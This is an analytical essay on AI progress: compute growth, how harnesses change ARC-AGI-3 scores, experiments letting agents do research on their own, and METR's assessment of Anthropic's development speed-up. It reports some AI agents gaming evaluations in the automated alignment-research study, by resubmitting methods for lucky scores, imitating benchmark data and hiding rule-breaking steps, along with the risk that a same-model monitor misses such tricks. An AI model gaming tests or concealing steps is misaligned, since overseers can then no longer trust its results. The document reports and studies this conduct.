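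Some of this saving is lost when the model is used, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one costs money to generate. GPT-5's training run was smaller, but Epoch counts only the final run that produced the model. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

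### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

Developers can also get more out of a model they have already trained by improving its harness. This is unusually easy to see on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize that consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public before the launch and found that people can solve all of them.

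ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model's scores depend heavily on which of two harnesses it runs in. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit the context window.

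| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With OpenAI's harness, effort hardly changed the score. A likely explanation is that on the standard harness Astra has to work the game out again from its own notes on each turn, and more reasoning helps it do so. The run that scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness cost about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7% on the standard harness cost about $26,000.

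When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested on the standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the misleading comparison itself. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a gain of almost 55 points in two months, which the harness can't explain.

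How much the harness adds probably varies from model to model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the context tripled Sol's score. The same changes raised Astra's score almost to the maximum, which left less room for a large multiple.

Astra's 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models, while its 99.9% score is closer to what a customer could get. The higher score is also more useful for testing whether a model is dangerous, because a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are predictable and have fixed goals, which makes them far simpler than most of what people do.

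### More chips and better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, from a year earlier, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If growth continued at that rate, the largest run of September 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷.

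Nobody outside the companies can check whether such a run took place. By early December 2026 there still seemed to be no well-supported public estimate of the training compute used for GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model of that year. Even for older models, Epoch AI labels many of its figures "low-precision" or "speculative", and the top of its range for Claude Opus 4 is four times the bottom. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers from the price of Claude Mythos Preview that it may be about five times as large as the model before it, but price is weak evidence of size. Models improved on the ECI in 2026, but outsiders can only guess how much of the improvement came from more training compute.

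Increases in training compute may have played a small part in earlier progress. Epoch notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew much faster, but they often didn't produce the best models.

Better algorithms work like extra compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given quality of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores instead, and its results are consistent with earlier work. If a developer's compute grew fivefold in a year and efficiency grew 2.8-fold, the combined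 effect would equal a 14-fold increase in compute. Using the low ends of the ranges for compute growth and efficiency gives a 7-fold increase, and using the high ends gives 32-fold. These efficiency estimates mostly predate reasoning models, so they may miss some of the largest recent gains.

In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined whether power, chips or training data would stop the growth before 2030 and judged that each obstacle could probably be overcome. DeepMind has an interest in that conclusion, but spending on compute is certainly rising. Epoch reports that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

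### What could slow it down

Some of the recent growth can happen only once. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the pretraining budget and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch cites, it catches up with pretraining after eight months. From then on, each tenfold increase multiplies the total cost several times. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that this growth couldn't last much more than a year. The ECI was still rising at its usual pace in September 2026. Without compute figures, it is hard to tell whether the companies found other sources of improvement or the limit arrived later than expected.

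Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token of text. An agent on a long task may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive one score at the end. Companies also have to build the practice tasks, and Epoch lists the time this takes among the bottlenecks. Both problems get worse as developers train agents on longer tasks.

Chip supply is the next constraint on scaling. Frontier companies have been able to expand faster than the world's supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to November 2026. At that rate, a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI chips and expanded fourfold a year would own all of them in a little over five years. Epoch expects chip production to limit the leading companies' growth well before then, perhaps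 within a few years. Speeding up production would be difficult when companies already invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI. Todd saw an early sign of shortage in spring 2026, when the price of renting compute rose 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year.

Large data centres also take time to build. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which growth should return to trend. Developers can spread a training run across several sites, so this is more of an inconvenience than a limit on the size of training runs.

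Training text may also run short. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla used. Their formula assumes fresh text and has no term for the harm from repeating text too often. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds such a term and finds that as data gets more expensive, the cheapest approach shifts towards training smaller models on less text, repeated more times. A shortage of text would then make further progress more expensive but not end it.

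Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Whether it does depends partly on whether more pretraining still improves models. If so, companies can go back to making models bigger once reinforcement learning becomes expensive. The result for GPT-4.5 suggests that more pretraining still helps, but this is evidence from only one model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but thought that further growth could come from either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

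The chip figures give some idea of how large a slowdown might be. If compute for frontier training runs grew 2.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would double 1.4 times a year instead of 2.3, or 40% less often. Progress in ability would probably slow by less, since better algorithms and harnesses would still add to it, unless those also depend on more and more compute for experiments. Ord could easily be right about a slowdown, but on these numbers progress would probably continue at a slower rate rather than stop. A pause in training wouldn't stop AI from improving either, since changes to a finished model can still help. OpenAI tripled one such model's score by changing two settings.

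## Research without human direction

Finding a better training method or harness is research, and the fifth step in the argument is that AI systems will do such research with little human direction. Research combines several jobs, and agents may be much better at some than at others. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to give shorter answers makes it hallucinate less. The researcher has to write the code, train the model and run the test, but also decide whether the question is worth a month of work and whether 200 test questions are enough to answer it. If the shorter answers contain fewer falsehoods, the researcher should notice that they also contain fewer statements of any kind, so the result may mean nothing.

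At OpenAI, people supplied most of the main ideas behind the recent models, and the company calls humans "still central" to AI development. Agents working on a research problem without human direction might do better or worse than this one company's division of work suggests. In 2026, several groups of researchers let agents try working this way.

### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent tried to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and to write its own paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's as they would conference submissions. The original papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their findings, and the reviewers had spent months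 on their own paper's question.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. They did all the engineering without human help. The authors firmly rejected both papers.

| What the authors scored | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
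| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They went wrong mainly in how they tested their ideas and reported the results. They used small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial finding.

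That is a serious mistake. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. An experiment with 40 test questions for each version would detect the improvement less than one time in ten, and detecting it four times in five would take about 1,250 questions each. An agent that runs the small experiment and reports that the method doesn't work has learned almost nothing about whether it does. The reviewers also complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and that the writing was so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered.

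The agents were instructed to get drafts reviewed by another AI agent and by outside AI tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed course after that. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent. They also ignored the page limit, so the papers wouldn't have met the conference's technical requirements anyway.

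So a model could recognise bad research when asked to review it, but an agent running on such a model couldn't use the criticism to produce good research. Better software might fix some of this, for example by enforcing a page limit or preventing an agent from stopping while it has money left. It is harder to imagine a simple rule that makes an agent abandon a weak experiment for a strong one. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them.

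The overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 leave little doubt about the verdict, even though there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A stronger objection is that the bar was very high. The original authors had worked for months, and few human researchers could produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. The test shows that these agents couldn't do first-rate research on their own in that time, but not how they compare with an average graduate student.

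If AI-written papers were sent to an ordinary conference, the reviewers would not know who wrote them, but Kirgis and colleagues think the results would be less informative. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

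### What $10,000 buys on NanoGPT

People don't have to argue about quality when the goal is a single number, such as training time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 successive records.

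METR (2026) used the contest to try out a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick progress and then level off, so they are better value than a person only below that budget. If agents were better value at every budget, there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, it would amount to automated AI research by many definitions.

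To estimate what the human work cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. These took roughly 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind the other records, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model's estimates for the six records with known times were too low. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

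METR then had six AI models try to speed up the record training run from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the models' solutions many times to check the gains. Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent progress by GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 was noise. METR estimated that human researchers would have achieved a 4% improvement for $10,000.

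The resulting horizons ran from $0 for the weakest models to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. After spending $3,300, in other words, Opus 4.8 had found about as much as a person would have found for the same money, and from then on a person would have been the better buy. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
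|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of human costs is probably too low. It leaves out the time contributors spent thinking about and discussing ideas, and the work behind research papers that inspired some of the records. The agents may therefore be better value than the headline horizons suggest. The 1% and 1.5% gains don't depend on this estimate and are more informative.

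Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, but a harness that spent less on them would raise the horizon less than that share suggests. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% improvement for free and then stopped improving, its horizon would have been only $3,750, because people would have had to spend that much to get the same improvement.

Running the agent again may not give a developer another 1.5%. METR compares research to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low branches, a second agent will find that the first has already picked them. The contributions fit this picture fairly well. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by recombining a few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. The maintainer would have rejected some of them as brittle, including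 one that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. Without the brittle changes, about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up (roughly 0.9%) and half of GPT-5.5's (roughly 0.5%) remained.

GPT-5.5 did have one idea that the maintainer called the "coolest one". It used its own logs to find where training was losing time, then reorganised how text reaches the chips. So agents can do more than adjust settings, and can make improvements of a kind that people often contribute.

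Agents contributed little to the NanoGPT problem, even though feedback was clear and took only minutes. This complicates the popular explanation that agents struggle with research because its feedback is slow and unclear. Good ideas are scarce on a problem that people have worked on for two years. Earlier agents had also contributed to the record METR started from, which left less for new agents to find.

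Newer models would probably do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three, in 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts a model's numbers. In its ranking, Fable 5's best run closed 81.7% of the gap to the target, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. That run took almost nine days, and the ranking's other figures imply that it had closed only about 41% after the first day. So Fable 5 seems to keep finding improvements for longer than Opus 4.8 before it levels off. The contests differ, and the ranking lists only each model's best result, so these percentages can't be converted into expenditure horizons.

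The expenditure horizon also leaves out people who work *with* agents, which is how most AI research happens now. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for further training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI. It does suggest that better models can save researchers a lot of time on this kind of task, whether or not the models could do it well alone.

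### Designing tests and marking philosophy

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on software tasks were still growing fast. They also tested models on work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

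Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgement. The designer has to decide what is worth knowing about a model, foresee how an agent might cheat, and consider whether a high score would really show the ability being tested. A flaw in the design may go unnoticed for months, until a model scores well and turns out to be useless at the job.

Accounts of how well the models did are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In the same article, it reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would want to use. The first statement may also be a journalist's simplification.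 The claim that no design was useful is therefore unconfirmed, but on either account the best models were borderline at most.

The improvement over a year matters as much as the level, since it suggests that models' judgement is getting better too. But labels like these have no units, so they can't show whether models improved as fast at designing evaluations as at programming, or how much further they have to go. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. In philosophy, experts also disagree about which arguments are good, so a model that disagrees with the human markers isn't necessarily wrong.

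### Automated researchers with a target to hit

The best evidence that agents can direct research themselves comes from a setting where people had made success unusually easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Opus 4.8, which Kirgis and colleagues also used.

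Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results on a leaderboard and could build on one another's code.

The score came from three to five existing benchmarks for each kind of behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

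*fraction closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

They then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 53% on an ordinary average but zero here. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one narrow symptom. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the test questions.

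Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden for each behaviour. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and on nearly all the tests with Petri, a program designed to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their methods didn't generalise. The variety of the benchmarks, which people had selected, was therefore important to their success.

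For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a fair contest. The human researchers had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the top-scoring one would look better than it was by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Experienced researchers would surely have done better with a few rounds of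 feedback.

In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues found that 30 new runs started from the researchers' ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So once people had specified the problem and the scoring, the agents could decide what to try without an expert's guidance, though they could still draw on published literature written by people.

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating by the agents. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid steps that broke the rules. The detected rate is low, but the program that approved the methods also ran on Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that another Opus 4.8 agent thought of.

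Most of the trained models were small, but Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and it scored close to the released model on the ten behaviours. The resulting model could still have had problems that those benchmarks don't measure.

### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

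Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers' first ideas, made a heavily optimised program 1.5% faster, and wrote papers that experts rejected. The model was the same each time, so the differences must come from the tasks and the harnesses. It did best where it could get scores quickly and easy improvements remained. The NanoGPT contest gave quick scores but had few easy improvements left. The NeurIPS questions had no score until experts read the papers.

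Sceptics and proponents disagree about whether training will close that last gap. Reinforcement learning can't easily train an agent directly to choose research directions, because nobody can quickly score those choices. The answer depends on whether an agent that learns to solve checkable problems also gets better at problems that can't be checked quickly.

Sceptics can point out that the known acceleration is in the subjects easiest to check. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement or a good understanding of an adversary. Naam adds that researchers who need to score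 results automatically will tend to choose clear-cut tasks, so their benchmarks would show rapid progress even if none of it carried over to messier work.

The other side can point to gains in judgement itself. Models got better at designing evaluations within a year, and agents proposed research directions much like those of the experts. Some skills should carry over, since planning, checking calculations and reading papers carefully are useful in almost any research. The two sides disagree about how much carries over and how quickly.

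The study by Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence on this point than it may appear. The training methods that the agents found worked on benchmarks they hadn't seen, but the agents had scores to guide them throughout, so the result doesn't show that they could do research as well without a benchmark. Repeating the shadow evaluations with stronger models would be a better test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with Fable 5 and Opus 5. If scores from expert reviewers rose along with scores on programming tasks, the case that skill carries over would be much stronger.

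AI development could also become largely automated without much carry-over, if people can turn questions that are slow to answer into ones that are quick to answer. METR expects some frontier research to be cheap to check, such as work on running a finished model more efficiently. Researchers can also test many changes to pretraining on small models first. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can cost millions of dollars. Someone has to judge when the small-model test is misleading, and the agents lacked that kind of judgement when they trusted their own tiny datasets.

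That weakness matters most in research on AI safety. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement can miss their errors. One such task is finding out whether a model has information that it doesn't reveal to its users. An agent could write a persuasive paper that reaches the wrong answer, and people might then deploy a system they would otherwise have kept back.

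## How much AI speeds up AI development: METR's assessment of Anthropic

Agents that can't do good research alone can still help researchers get more done. The sixth step in the argument is that this help speeds up AI development as a whole, so that models improve more in a year than they used to. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

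Progress is "twice as fast" when models improve at twice the previous rate, for example if a company's best model used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gains 20. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model is twice as good or that the staff are working at double speed.

### What METR was allowed to look at

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on running agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. The blogger Zvi quotes METR's list at length, and its remark that Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

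METR did not try the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. METR was a bit like an auditor who could see the company's books and talk to some of its accountants but did not visit the warehouse.

The unreleased models were still the most valuable part of the data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Outsiders who follow only public launches would have missed all three. METR could place such a model on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

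METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also had no obvious wish to find an acceleration. Its staff had thought a large one would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and progress depends heavily on compute.

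### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Todd thinks Anthropic's version probably contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two years.

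METR also made a looser judgement, based on everything it saw, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some internal disagreement.

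The looser range is the better one to remember, because the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way the index turns benchmark results into points. The way results become points matters a great deal. Suppose three successive models solve 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 problems. If the problems get harder in even steps, the two gains are equal. If the 30 problems newly solved by the third model are much harder than the 30 newly solved by the second, the second gain is bigger, and progress seems to have sped up.

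Nobody knows how the difficulty of the tasks is really distributed. METR tried different assumptions and got acceleration factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores therefore can't establish a doubling on their own, and much of the other evidence isn't public.

A faster year can also come from a one-time gain rather than a lasting acceleration. For example, a company whose scores usually rise by 12 points a year might have one very good idea that adds an extra 10 points at once. Its scores would rise by 22 points that year, or 1.8 times the usual amount, but by only 12 the next year. With a lasting acceleration, scores would keep rising by more than 12 points a year.

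Claude Mythos Preview looked like a jump of this kind. Zvi accepts that someone who studied only the released models could argue for one jump at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which makes that harder to argue. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they are also why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its small model Haiku 5.5. The unreleased models are a good reason to prefer the steeper line, but three models that finished training within a few months of one another can't show that it will last.

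*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which METR lists as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic had been improving at three quarters of the industry's pace, 1.9 times its old pace would be about 1.4 times the industry's, and part of the near-doubling would be Anthropic catching up with other developers.

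Public scores for the whole industry don't show a doubling either. On Epoch's index, the best score has risen at a steady pace since September 2024. Anthropic may have sped up while others haven't, other companies may also have better models they haven't released, or the difference may come from the tasks in Anthropic's index. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report gives no direct evidence about other companies.

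### Ruling out training compute

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that the explanation isn't simply that the company bought more chips.

Steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration. If a model's score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by five, a company that uses five times as much compute every year will have scores that rise in a straight line. To double the slope with compute alone, the company would have to multiply its compute by at least 25 every year instead of 5. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. So METR's conclusion is plausible even to someone who can't see the figures behind it.

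But it rules out only one alternative explanation for the speed-up. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, and money can also pay for more researchers, better training data and more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

Some of the new progress also came from people's ideas. Anthropic interviewed the staff behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, "not AI assistance" (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). The models available at the time had given no significant help. This is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

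Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined, and attributed it mainly to reasoning models. People invented the training method behind those models, so an acceleration alone is poor evidence that AI is doing the research.

### Where the 80% comes from

For October 2026, METR estimates that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is subjective, and METR considers it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

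The figure is easiest to read as AI's share of the extra pace. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the additional 1, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. If the pace actually rose only to 1.3, AI supplied 0.24 of the additional 0.3.

METR reached its view partly by elimination and partly from what staff told it. A large acceleration needs some input that has grown unusually fast. Training compute had grown, but no faster than before, while staff were using AI far more and described large benefits from it. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Interviewees said AI helped mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, though some described early signs of it working more independently.

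This is reasonable, but eliminating explanations works badly when the remaining factors all increased at the same time. Anthropic hired people, earned more money, ran more experiments and used more AI in the same year, and each probably made the others more useful. A new researcher and good AI agents may contribute more together than separately, and there is no correct way to divide the extra contribution between them. The company could learn more by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams for a few months, but it has an obvious reason not to, since this would probably slow their work.

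I would therefore put less trust in the 80% than in the finding that something other than training compute sped Anthropic up.

### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger speedup than METR did. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster they worked with the best internal model. The average in October was about 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

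An average of such votes can also mislead. If nine people say 3 and one says 100, the average is nearly 13. In its own survey on the subject, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. In METR's earlier trial, software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which supports this warning.

But suppose the staff are right. Their company still wouldn't develop models 12 times faster, because AI doesn't speed up everything that has to happen. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

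*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

If AI makes 55 hours of a 100-hour project 12 times faster, those 55 hours shrink to 4.6. The other 45 hours remain, so the project takes just under 50 hours, an overall speed-up of about 2. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has published the share of Anthropic's work that AI speeds up this much, but they show that a 12-fold speed-up for the individual is compatible with a 2-fold speed-up for the company.

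| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work goes 6 times faster | 12 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

If AI assists with 55% of the work, doubling the speed-up on that work from 6 to 12 times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0 times. This could be why the staff's estimates doubled in a few months while the company's pace did not obviously double. Using AI for more of the work would increase the overall speed-up much more.

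Some of the remaining 45 hours are spent waiting. Researchers may prepare an experiment in an afternoon and still wait a week for chips, and working faster doesn't shorten a training run. Deciding what a confusing result means may not go any faster either.

A weakness of the formula is that it assumes a fixed mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever has become faster. If preparing an experiment takes an hour instead of two days, a researcher will run experiments that weren't worth the time before, and some of them will produce useful results.

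A July note by METR (2026) used a standard economics formula that accounts for the share of time researchers spend coding. If they spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code, they are 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under the formula. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

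METR's reasons include that AI may need more lines to do the same job and that much of the additional code may be barely useful. If half the new code is padding, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the formula gives 2 instead of 2.8. When METR assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result was between 2.3 and 2.7. These figures concern researchers' output, and the lab's overall progress may speed up less because researchers may still have to wait for the same chips.

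Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. Its best guess is that AI progress would go 1.75 times faster if employees worked four times faster. If the relationship keeps the same form at higher speeds, progress would double if staff worked about 5.6 times faster, and would be about 2.7 times as fast if they truly worked 12 times faster. Redwood doubted that Mythos had made anyone four times faster, and its own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times.

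So for METR's doubling to be right, staff must be getting far more from AI than Redwood thought they were getting from Mythos, but less than they themselves reported in October. That isn't implausible, because the models have improved since then, but it is a large change in a short time.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic was already publishing estimates of this kind before METR got involved, but the early ones were not very good. Its February 2026 report on the risks of its current models relied partly on a small staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because Anthropic had asked too few people, framed the questions badly and counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR still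 agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the model in question was very low.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

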